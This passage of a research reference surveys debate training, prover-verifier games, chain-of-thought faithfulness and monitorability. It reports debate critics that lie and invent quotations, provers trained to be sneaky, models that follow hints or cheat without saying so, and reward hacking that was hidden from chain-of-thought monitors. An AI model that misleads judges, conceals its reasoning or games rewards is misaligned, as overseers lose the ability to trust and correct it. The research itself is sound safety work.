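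Asking the critic to be honest made no difference. In most runs, it was instructed to confirm correct solutions and point out only errors that mattered. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because its reward was higher when the judge rejected the solution. It pointed out real gaps, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems and wrote in bold and capital letters. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that behaves like a zealous lawyer, and even one that lies, as long as the solver's answers improve. They admit that the bold and capital letters don't inspire confidence.

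Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, saw worse behaviour in a similar experiment. Their debaters were copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was a Llama model with 8 billion. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When it had two turns, it sometimes agreed with the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

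Even so, the solver's accuracy kept rising, and it ended up higher than without a critic but lower than with training on true answers. The solver could improve because training compares its attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, the solver nearly always loses, but right solutions still earn twice as much reward on average. If the judge rejected everything, every attempt would earn the same reward and the solver would have nothing to learn from. That may be what happened at Google DeepMind before the word limits.

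Wells and colleagues warn against reading too much into the gain in accuracy, because it comes from a single set of runs and they spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, so it had less room to improve by honest means.

Letting the solver rebut the critic might keep the critic in check. Brown-Cohen and Kenton tried this with a weakened judge, which had to answer in under 50 words without reasoning first. The critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply raised its accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal, although the solver's replies were full of capital letters and accusations too. A rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge.

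### Does the critic need training as well?

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) suggests that a critic may help just as much without training. Its researchers imitated training by choosing among many attempts. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker judge scored every combination. Picking the highest-scoring of n random solutions then stands in for training the solver. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance of ending up with the one ranked r is

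(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

Ten draws from 50 solutions include the judge's favourite about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. The researchers could select critiques the same way, favouring those that most lowered the solver's score.

On programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, but selecting for more damaging critiques barely changed the solver's accuracy. The experiment covered only 28 questions, so it could have missed a small benefit.

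Brown-Cohen and Kenton found the opposite in preliminary runs, where critics that didn't learn alongside the solver were no better than having no critic. This may be because Arcadia Alignment's method treats each question separately. A solver in real training can find a trick that gets past a fixed critic and then use it on every question, so the critic may have to keep learning too. If so, choosing among many attempts will make fixed critics look safer than they are.

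### When a critic helps a weak judge

A critic can improve a judge's verdicts only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge uses it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, without any training. It compared debate with a single adviser defending its own answer rather than an assigned one. The gains in the table are in *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to how well the judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

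| Debaters and judge | Gain from debate, points | Judge checked, one adviser, % | Judge checked, debate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | 1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the unaided judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. Because both problems occurred in the same pairs, the experiment can't show which mattered more. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

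*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a critic that helped a judge catch a faulty program. The program had to build a tree (a branching diagram) with n points and a given total for the sizes of its branches, where a branch's size is the number of points in it. With three points, the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program rejected only totals smaller than 3. Without the critic, the judge tried the sample cases and approved the program. When the critic pointed out that a total of 3 should be impossible, the judge worked through that case and rejected the program.

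In one case where debate failed, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong result for n = 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks but credited the program with a special rule for zero that it didn't have.

When debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. In training, this is more useful than stopping them from rejecting right answers, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

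Getting the judge to respond to arguments may be the harder condition to meet. Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained one critic to label solutions as right or wrong, rewarding it when its labels matched the true answers, and it learned to do this well. They rewarded another critic when the judge reached the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or that it too rarely changed its verdict in response to the critic.

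### Why mathematics may be a special case

Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached correct answers in mathematics through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems published within the previous few months. The judge in these experiments has to decide whether the final answer is right, and a critic who exposes a bad step hasn't shown that the answer is wrong, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself. In this respect, mathematics is a harder test than a research plan, which can often be rejected for a serious flaw in its reasoning.

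Mathematics is easier in other respects. The judge in Google DeepMind's experiment could solve about two thirds of the problems without help, so it could often check a claim against its own working. Nobody can do that with a 30-year forecast or a question of taste, and a persuasive bad argument about either may be much harder to tell from a good one. Human judges may also respond differently from AI judges, as they did in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. None of the experiments that trained models to debate used a human judge.

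The researchers kept the known answers out of the reward but used them to measure accuracy, which collapsed when the critic could write as much as it liked and recovered under a word limit. Developers training a model to write research proposals would have no known answers to reveal such a collapse. They could reuse the limits that worked in mathematics and hope they suit proposals. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest having a more capable model, which takes no part in the training, grade the results. That model could catch tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not mistakes that both of them make.

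## Can reasoning be made easy to check without losing accuracy?

Models have lost a good deal of accuracy when trained to solve problems and convince a checker in the same text. Researchers call this loss the *legibility tax*. Later experiments mostly avoided it by training the two skills separately, but they generally didn't test whether people could check the results.

### The prover-verifier game

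Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school arithmetic problems, rewarding only correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from before this training, according to *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

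The team then tried a *prover-verifier game*. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be right. The verifier's original training used about a thousandth as much computing as the prover's. Each round has three stages:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. When its instructions tell it to be helpful, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. When they tell it to be sneaky, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
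3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones that worked, join the verifier's examples. Both models then go back to their original state and start the next round.

The rounds repeat until the sneaky prover can no longer find wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so Shawna is 9 and her father is 45. In the first round, a sneaky solution contained the error 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, a sneaky solution gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, so a reader has to go back to the question to see that Shawna's age is wrong.

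To test whether the game also helped people, the team had 75 contractors judge the helpful prover's solutions without notes or a calculator, again in 45 seconds each. They collected nearly 16,000 judgements. By the last round, people judged these solutions as accurately as they had judged the original model's, although the prover now solved many more problems. But the prover's accuracy had risen only half as much as it did when training rewarded correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracy at about 60% with the game and 80% with training for correctness alone, a legibility tax of about 20 percentage points.

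That figure depends on when the correctness-only training stopped. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used an earlier version of that model, which was less accurate but easier to read. However, they knew of no principled way to choose one.

The verifier's size also mattered. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. The team couldn't rule out poor settings as the cause, but suspected that a very weak verifier can't check the work at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. If they are right about weak verifiers, the method may stop working with people as the verifiers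 once AI systems are far enough ahead of them in ability.

### Where the tax might come from

The reward in the game may itself discourage some correct answers. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch. The helpful prover's reward is

- V′ if the solution is correct and V′ is above zero,
- −V′ if the solution is wrong and V′ is above zero,
- −1 if V′ is zero or below, whether the solution is right or wrong.

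A correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing therefore gets no more reward than an unconvincing wrong one. When correct solutions are hard to follow, the prover gets little reward for producing them. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspected that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

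They thought they might also have overestimated the tax because the prover had to find the answer and justify it in the same text. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a solution people could check.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee built such a translator. They trained a small Llama model to solve school arithmetic problems, then froze it. They trained a second copy to rewrite the first model's solutions so that an even smaller verifier would accept them, and reduced its reward whenever it changed the final answer. A "sneaky" translator, which was given the correct answer, learned to write convincing arguments for wrong answers.

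| Model | Correct on new problems, % |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 |
| Solver, trained only for correctness | 57.0 |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy disappeared. This was almost bound to happen, because the reward required the translator to keep the answer. The harder task is to help readers notice the 43% of answers that were wrong. Kim and Lee didn't test this with people. They report only that the rewritten solutions were generally shorter and more structured.

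In Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game, the prover achieved only about a quarter of the improvement that correctness-only training gave, compared with half in OpenAI's, so the loss of accuracy varies with the set-up. Kim and Lee also point out a possible cause unrelated to combining two aims, which is that the prover had to start writing its proof without reasoning first.

A translator has a drawback for anyone who wants to know how the solver reached its answer, since its text is a justification written afterwards. (The solver's own text may not be a reliable guide either, as Du and colleagues warn.)

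Researchers have also tried to make the original reasoning easier to follow. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* describes a method that cuts off a model's reasoning a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Three other models continue from each point, and the method rewards the first model when their answers match its own. The table shows Qwen3-14B's average results across four sets of reasoning questions. An AI grader scored readability.

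| What training rewarded | Correct, % | Readability, % |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.3 | 93.2 |
| Reasoning that others can follow | 48.1 | 94.7 |
| Correct answers | 54.0 | 91.1 |
| Both, in a single reward | 49.8 | 93.2 |
| Both, in separate stages | 53.0 | 94.1 |

Training with a single reward for both aims left the model less accurate than it was before training. Another version used separate stages, the second of which taught the model correct answers without directly training its reasoning text. That model was only one point less accurate than the one trained for correctness alone, and its reasoning was slightly more readable.

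A single reward can work if its two parts don't conflict. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) also had another model finish the reasoning, but they rewarded the original model only if the other one reached the correct answer. On a set of competition problems, their model scored 77.0%, compared with 76.2% after ordinary correctness training. On school arithmetic, it scored 92.0%, compared with 89.4%. In the multi-listener method, a model could earn reward for leading other models to a wrong answer, which may explain why that reward conflicted with correctness and this one didn't.

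In *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025), West, Anderson and colleagues trained a model while having a weaker one take over at random points to write part of the solution. The stronger model learned to avoid jargon that the weaker one couldn't continue from, and its accuracy on school mathematics stayed high.

Some requirements reduce accuracy very little. *DeepSeek-R1* reports training a model with 7 billion parameters with and without a reward for keeping to one language. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages during training. The rewarded model kept to one language and did about as well in mathematics, but slightly worse in coding. This is a cleaner comparison than the one between R1-Zero and its retrained version. However, text in a single language can still be impossible to follow.

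### Whose reasoning helps a weaker reader?

For the weaker-model test mentioned earlier, Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 chains of thought from twelve open models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They asked two much smaller models for an answer after the first 2% of each chain of thought, the first 4%, and so on. A model's score is

the average, over x = 2%, 4%, …, 100%, of the share of problems that the small models get right after reading the first x%.

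They used only problems that all the larger models had solved. In a separate test, small models acted as monitors, judging whether whole solutions were right. The last column below gives the monitors' F1 score on naturally occurring math mistakes. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of wrong solutions the monitors caught with the share of their alarms that were correct.

| Model | Own accuracy, % | Rank for helping small models | Monitors' F1 |
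|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 1 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 3 | 0.85 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76 | 9 | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 11 | 0.47 |

The most accurate model was nearly the least helpful, and across all twelve models the correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was −0.39. But Kimi-K2-Thinking was the third most accurate and the most helpful, so a model can be both. The models also differ in size, training and length of reasoning, so the correlation can't show how making one model's reasoning more helpful would affect its accuracy. Roytburg and colleagues ask whether the trade-off is inevitable or exists because developers haven't tried to avoid it.

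The link between how much reasoning helps small models and how easy it is to monitor was strong in mathematics and weaker in logic. In science, the link disappeared after the researchers controlled for length, probably because the monitors lacked the facts they needed. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) similarly found that the value of a partial chain of thought depends on the task and on how competent its reader already is.

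### What people find hard

Longer reasoning tended to help the small models, with a correlation of 0.68 between length and helpfulness, but people complain about length. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) gave nine experienced users a chain of thought containing errors and asked them to find and explain the errors. Several said it was too long and had no summary. Four couldn't trace conclusions back to their premises because the model kept revising earlier steps. To check facts, participants searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

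The team then built a tool that draws the reasoning as a diagram and marks suspicious steps in red. In a test on 13 chains of thought, it caught 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the steps it marked were wrong. Sixteen people tried the tool on two examples. One, a mathematics student, followed the red links back through 97 steps to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the thousands digit. Another noticed that the model had recalled a baseball statistic with the words "but I'm not sure" and later treated it as fact.

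Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating errors. The study had no group that read only the text, so it's unclear whether participants found more errors with the tool than they would have in plain text.

Summaries might make long reasoning easier to check. *Accordion-Thinking* (2026) trains a model to summarise each stage of its reasoning as it goes. Two people checked 20 of these summaries and found that only one left out something critical. That is encouraging, but a reader who sees only the summaries can't check the steps they summarise.

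Shorter text can also be harder to read. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) examined chats, coding sessions and essays by nine leading or nearly leading models and some smaller ones, counting features that earlier research had linked to slow or difficult reading. All nine used more unusual word pairs than human writers did, and more often used verbs that normally need a living subject with subjects that aren't alive, as when a software bug "bites". Most also stacked more nouns together and left more distance between related words, such as a subject and its verb.

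To test whether the content required such wording, the team machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back. Most of the difficult features became less common, so easier wording was usually available. Translation tends to replace unusual wording in any text, but that can't fully explain the result, because it made little difference to the word pairs of the small Llama models. In the Olmo family, these effects grew from the base model to the version trained to follow instructions, and again in the reasoning version.

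Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code rewards models for packing information into few words. To test this, they trained a small model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences, with a penalty for length. When they set no limit on how far the model could drift from its original behavior, it dropped the optional "that" from over 98% of the sentences where it had a choice, whereas people keep or drop it depending on context. The effect spread to other phrases with an optional "that", but to only one of four unrelated constructions, so the experiment explains only part of the change in style.

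The trend can reverse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 measures of difficulty, although only eight of the differences were clearly larger than the margin of error. Clark and colleagues measured the text itself but not how well people understood it. They also studied what models write to users, which may differ from the models' chains of thought.

### Is the tax inherent?

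The large loss of accuracy on school mathematics seems to come mainly from the training method. It appeared when one model had to learn to be both correct and convincing in the same text, and it shrank or vanished when researchers separated the two goals or chose rewards that didn't conflict. These experiments don't show the lasting loss that the argument from competition depends on.

But a translator can preserve accuracy and still leave people unable to use some of the answers. Suppose a solver gets 90 problems out of 100 right, and a careful reader can confirm 60 of the correct answers from the translations. The system is still 90% accurate, but someone who acts only on confirmed answers loses a third of the correct ones. Some loss of this kind is probably unavoidable, though for school arithmetic it should be close to zero, given enough time. For questions such as the ten-year forecast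 discussed earlier, it may be large however good the translator is.

An experiment could measure both losses with one solver and problems that the readers couldn't solve themselves. Researchers would randomly assign readers to see the solver's own reasoning, a translation of it, or a solution by a copy of the solver trained in the ordinary game. Letting this copy reason privately before writing its proof would test Kim and Lee's second explanation. Half the solutions would be wrong, and some of those would come from a model trained to mislead. The main result would be the share of correct solutions that readers accept when they accept no more than, say, 5% of the wrong ones.

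If private reasoning brought the copy's accuracy up to the solver's, the original loss of accuracy would have come from the experiment's set-up. The researchers would then repeat the test with harder problems, better translators and more reading time. If readers could confirm fewer of the correct answers as the problems got harder, even with an hour for each and the best translator, better training would be unlikely to remove the remaining trade-off between accuracy and ease of checking.

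## Is the written reasoning what produced the answer?

A model's chain of thought often leaves out something that determined the answer, and the best models can now solve fairly hard problems without writing out their reasoning first. The text is most trustworthy on problems the model couldn't solve without writing it, but there are fewer of these than there were a year ago.

Nobody can measure faithfulness directly, so researchers test it indirectly. They plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the written reasoning mentions it, change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or set problems where a program can check every step. Some also try to read the answer from inside the network while the model is still writing.

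### Planting a hint

Suppose a model usually answers C to a multiple-choice question. Researchers add the sentence "An expert thinks the answer is B" and ask again, many times. If the model now usually answers B, the hint must be the reason, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it.

Turpin and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023, when models wrote out their reasoning only if asked. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, published in 2025 by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested newer models that had learned to reason at length. Du and colleagues summarise both studies as finding that the models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it.

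The result depends on how much work it takes to use the hint. Arav Dhoot tested eleven models and found that they readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones. But when using a hint required a calculation, the models had to write the calculation out in their reasoning. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that models need written reasoning as working memory on hard tasks.

Cheating provides a similar test without a planted hint. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models often didn't reason about cheating in their chains of thought.

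Mentioning the hint doesn't prove that the written reasoning affected the answer either. Du and colleagues gave a small Qwen model 100 stories in which, by strong consensus, the author had behaved badly, along with a hint suggesting that the author hadn't. The model took the author's side 37% of the time without the hint and 95% with it. The researchers then restarted the model from many points along its reasoning. At least one step clearly changed how likely the model was to reach its final answer in 58% of responses without the hint, but in only 15% with it. In most responses with the hint, the hint had apparently settled the answer at the start, and later steps made no difference even when they mentioned it. The usual test would still count the responses that mentioned the hint as faithful.

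### Finding the steps that mattered

Another test is to alter the written reasoning or cut it short. If the answer stays the same, the altered or removed part probably wasn't needed. Lanham and colleagues ran this test in 2023 and found signs that chains of thought might be unfaithful, especially in larger models.

Du and colleagues use their restarts to measure each step separately, with 50 from just before the step and 50 from just after it. The change in how often the model reaches its original answer is the step's *advantage*:

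advantage = (share reaching the answer after the step) − (share reaching it before the step).

In the geometry problem at the start of this reference, the model's second expression of doubt had an advantage of 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

A step can be necessary even if it has no advantage. If a model would work out a sum correctly however it phrased the next line, no particular line improves its chances, though it may still need to write one. The measure finds the points where the outcome changed, which is what someone would want to know after a surprising answer.

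Such moments were rare. In the main test, fewer than 2% of the steps changed the chances by a clear margin. Du and colleagues asked language models to find them from the text alone, and trained some of these readers for the task. When the trained readers picked out the 0.5% of steps that they rated most important, their success depended on whether the solution had reached the right answer:

| Solutions | Picked steps that had mattered, % | Approximate limit set by noise in the measurements, % |
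|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 55–60 | 61 |
| Right answers | 8–16 | 72 |

The good result for wrong answers may overstate the readers' skill. In many of those solutions, the step that mattered was the one where the model stated its final answer, sometimes without having built up to it, and a reader could learn to pick that step every time. The poor result for right answers is more of a problem for anyone hoping to learn from AI. It suggests that a reader who studies a correct solution to find out how the model discovered it will usually pick the wrong step. These readers were all language models. People might do better, but they would have only the same text to go on.

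### Checking every step by program

If a model's written reasoning doesn't support its conclusion, it may not be an accurate record of how the model reached that conclusion. Puduppully and colleagues used school arithmetic problems, where a program can check exactly whether the reasoning supports the answer because the correct quantities for each step are known.

In one of their problems, every salt marsh has 21 manatees and every manatee has 21 salivary glands. A later step has to add the number of salivary glands per manatee to another quantity. If a solution adds the number of manatees per marsh instead, the total and the arithmetic are still right. A reader has to go back to the question to notice the mistake.

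Errors of this sort became common as the problems got harder. The model was trained only on valid solutions to problems with up to 15 operations, and nothing in that training encouraged it to hide anything. The share of its correct answers that followed an invalid derivation rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and to the 31.6% mentioned earlier at 23. Just over half of the invalid solutions at 23 operations passed every check of form and arithmetic, and failed only when the program compared them with the question.

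The model had only 124 million parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about leading systems. Puduppully and colleagues also note that they measured validity rather than faithfulness. A solution that uses the wrong 21 might still accurately record a mistake that happened to lead the model to the right answer.

A second experiment shows that written working can help a model even when parts of it mean nothing to a reader. The researchers trained models on solutions whose opening sentences they had scrambled into word fragments and symbols. With about a tenth of the sentences scrambled, a model solved 60.1% of the hardest problems, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean solutions. With 30% scrambled, it solved 75% of problems with 15 operations, compared with 25% for a model that wrote no working. Scrambling still more eventually destroyed the benefit.

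### When the answer comes before the argument

A model may also settle on an answer early and then keep writing as if it were still deciding. Researchers call this *performative* reasoning. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for it in nine open models on seven sets of reasoning questions.

They used the *logit lens*, which translates the numbers in one of the model's layers into the words the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. They treated the model as committed to the correct answer once that answer had a probability above 30%. (Thresholds between 10% and 50% gave similar results.) At each step, they compared whether the model had committed to the answer with whether the text had stated it yet.

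The text and the internal signal agreed at 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement ranged from 4.4% for one model on planning puzzles to 91.6% for another on general knowledge, and depended more on the type of question than on the model. In 58.0% of the roughly 168,000 mismatches, the text continued but the internal signal hardly changed. When Li and colleagues replaced the text of these steps, accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, so those steps weren't producing the answer.

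Some of this has innocent explanations. A model may be checking its work, just as a mathematician who sees the answer at once may still write out a proof. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect a model settling early on a wrong one. Writing improved accuracy most on the kinds of question where the timing matched worst, which would be strange if the text played no part in producing the answer. The finding is about timing, and it means readers can't assume that a model was undecided just because its text sounds undecided. Li and colleagues mention separate work by Boppana and colleagues that found the same behaviour, especially on easier tasks, where a model has less need to write.

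### Working without writing

How often a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on how much it can do before it writes anything. Researchers measure this by telling a model to give only its answer and comparing its results with the time people take. *Think Fast*, a study described in Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. The study covered 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly once a year.

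GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of that trend. AISI tested how well it could solve mathematics problems without writing any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that it solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models tested could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes at most. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

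*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar figure by a less reliable method. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of questions from *Think Fast*, so there were too few hard tasks left to show its limit. A straightforward calculation on the short-answer questions gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks, lasting between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Their final guess was 15 to 40 minutes, with anything from 8 minutes to an hour possible. At one doubling a year, going from 3 minutes to 19 would have taken more than two and a half years, but Astra came out within months of GPT-5.5.

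These figures describe how hard the problems are for people. They don't mean that Astra can carry out 40 minutes of any kind of human thought unseen, and its results varied greatly between tasks:

| Task, answered without writing | GPT-5.5, % correct | Astra, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Graduate-level science | 64 | 89 |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |
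| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |

Astra's horizon was about 24 minutes for competition mathematics but only a minute and a half for sudoku. A horizon also describes tasks that a model fails half the time. At an 80% success rate, Astra's estimate with the imaginary tasks falls from 19 minutes to about a minute and a half. A model that had to carry out a long plan dependably would therefore probably still benefit from writing it down.

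Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics questions also rose by about 12 percentage points when the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but a transformer does some computation at every token it reads, so the extra tokens probably let Astra do more of it before answering.

### Why unwritten reasoning is improving

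The dispute over Astra concerned its looped architecture, but OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identifies a cause of unwritten reasoning that would be harder to avoid. Models reason better without writing if they learned to predict text better in their first stage of training. OpenAI measures this by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model gives the correct next token a higher probability. A model that typically gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Some changes of architecture also improve unwritten reasoning, but every developer tries to lower perplexity, because that is the main purpose of this stage of training.

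draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two go together, and wants all the leading companies to publish figures for both. Models with lower perplexity tend to be newer and to differ in other ways, so a comparison between finished models can't show how much of the improvement comes from better prediction. But if the link is as strong as this evidence suggests, forbidding looped models would slow the growth of unwritten reasoning without stopping it.

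This also limits what older faithfulness tests can show about newer models. The models in Dhoot's experiments revealed the hints that required a calculation because they couldn't do the calculation without writing it out. A model that could might use the same hint without revealing it in its written reasoning.

### Controlling the text

A model may leave things out of its written reasoning because it has no need to write them. It might also leave things out deliberately, if it could control what it writes while it reasons. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported in March 2026 that models were very bad at controlling what they write.

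OpenAI gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as using only lower-case letters, avoiding certain words or ending every sentence with a particular word. The models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote that they were breaking an instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding does not explain the failures. Telling the models that somebody was monitoring the text raised compliance only slightly. Compliance was somewhat higher in larger models and lower when the reasoning was longer. In one small model, it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

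Findings from later in the year were less reassuring. According to The Stack, AISI confirmed in September OpenAI's finding that Astra had more control over its chain of thought. In November, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase control. That seems to contradict the March result, but the March example was a single small model that practised only mathematics, and the effect may well depend on what the training rewards. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's December tests, newer models were better than older ones at leaving out specified content, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

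Some of this ability may be older than these reports suggest. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any of the models current in October, and that nobody had noticed because OpenAI's test didn't exist when Google released the model.

All these tests measure whether a model can follow an explicit instruction about its text. They don't show how often models shape their reasoning without being told to, and AISI gives no figure for ordinary use. A model would also need a reason to hide what it was doing.

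Training can create such a reason by accident. Cheng quotes Google's safety document for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the reward depended partly on the chain of thought. The share of the model's reward hacks that the chain of thought didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by about a quarter, while mentions of it in the chain of thought fell by 61%. In a comparable run where the reward couldn't depend on the chain of thought, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Korbak and colleagues had warned about this effect, which occurred without any instruction to conceal anything.

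### Rewarding informative text

If training can make a chain of thought less revealing, it may be able to do the opposite. *Monitorability Is Trainable* proposes an extra stage of training that rewards text for being informative about the model's own output. It works like this:

1. The model answers the same question several times, writing a new chain of thought each time.
2. For each answer, the researchers calculate how probable the model finds it after its own chain of thought, and how probable it finds it after each of the others.
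3. The reward is higher when the answer is much more probable after its own chain of thought than it is on average.

For n chains of thought z₁ … zₙ, the reward for answer oᵢ to question x is

rᵢ = (1 / length of oᵢ) × [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log (average over k of P(oᵢ | x, zₖ))].

Suppose there are four attempts, and one produces a one-token answer. The model gives that answer a probability of 0.8 after that attempt's chain of thought, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If all four chains of thought consisted of remarks like "this needs careful thought", the answer would be equally probable after each and the reward would be zero.

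No monitor takes part in this training, so the model can't learn to fool one. But the model could earn a high reward by inventing a private code in which "carefully", for example, meant answer B. To discourage this, the method penalises the model if a given text starts to lead it to different answers. The method also concentrates on the least informative chains of thought, because a monitor would struggle with those.

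The researchers first tried the method on a model they had trained to write shorter reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, shortening the reasoning had lowered the model's combined score for legibility and coverage from 3.79 to 3.48 on Emmons and colleagues' scale of 0 to 4. The new training recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss.

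They also repaired a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and conceal it. The results show why the penalty matters:

| Training | Cheating that the monitor caught, % | False alarms, % |
|---|---|---|
| None after it learned to conceal | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Reward for informative text, with the penalty | 37.4 | 3.9 |
| Reward for informative text, without the penalty | 54.5 | 20.1 |

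Rewarding the model only for writing longer text raised the share of cheating caught to just 3.9%, so the improvement didn't come from added length. Even with the improvement, the monitor missed more than 60% of the cheating.

A higher score may mean that the model has begun to reveal what it was already doing, or that it has switched to a different way of answering that is easier to describe. The switch could be an improvement if the old way was cheating, but it wouldn't reveal how the model had reached its earlier answers.

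*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that faithfulness increased along with the improvements. But the reward favors text that predicts the answer, and such text may still omit the cause. In the hint test, for example, nearly every attempt may end in B because of the expert's supposed opinion. B is then about equally probable after any of the texts, so the reward is close to zero whether a text cites the hint as the reason or gives a made-up argument for B.

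## Where does AI reason better than people, and how is that known?

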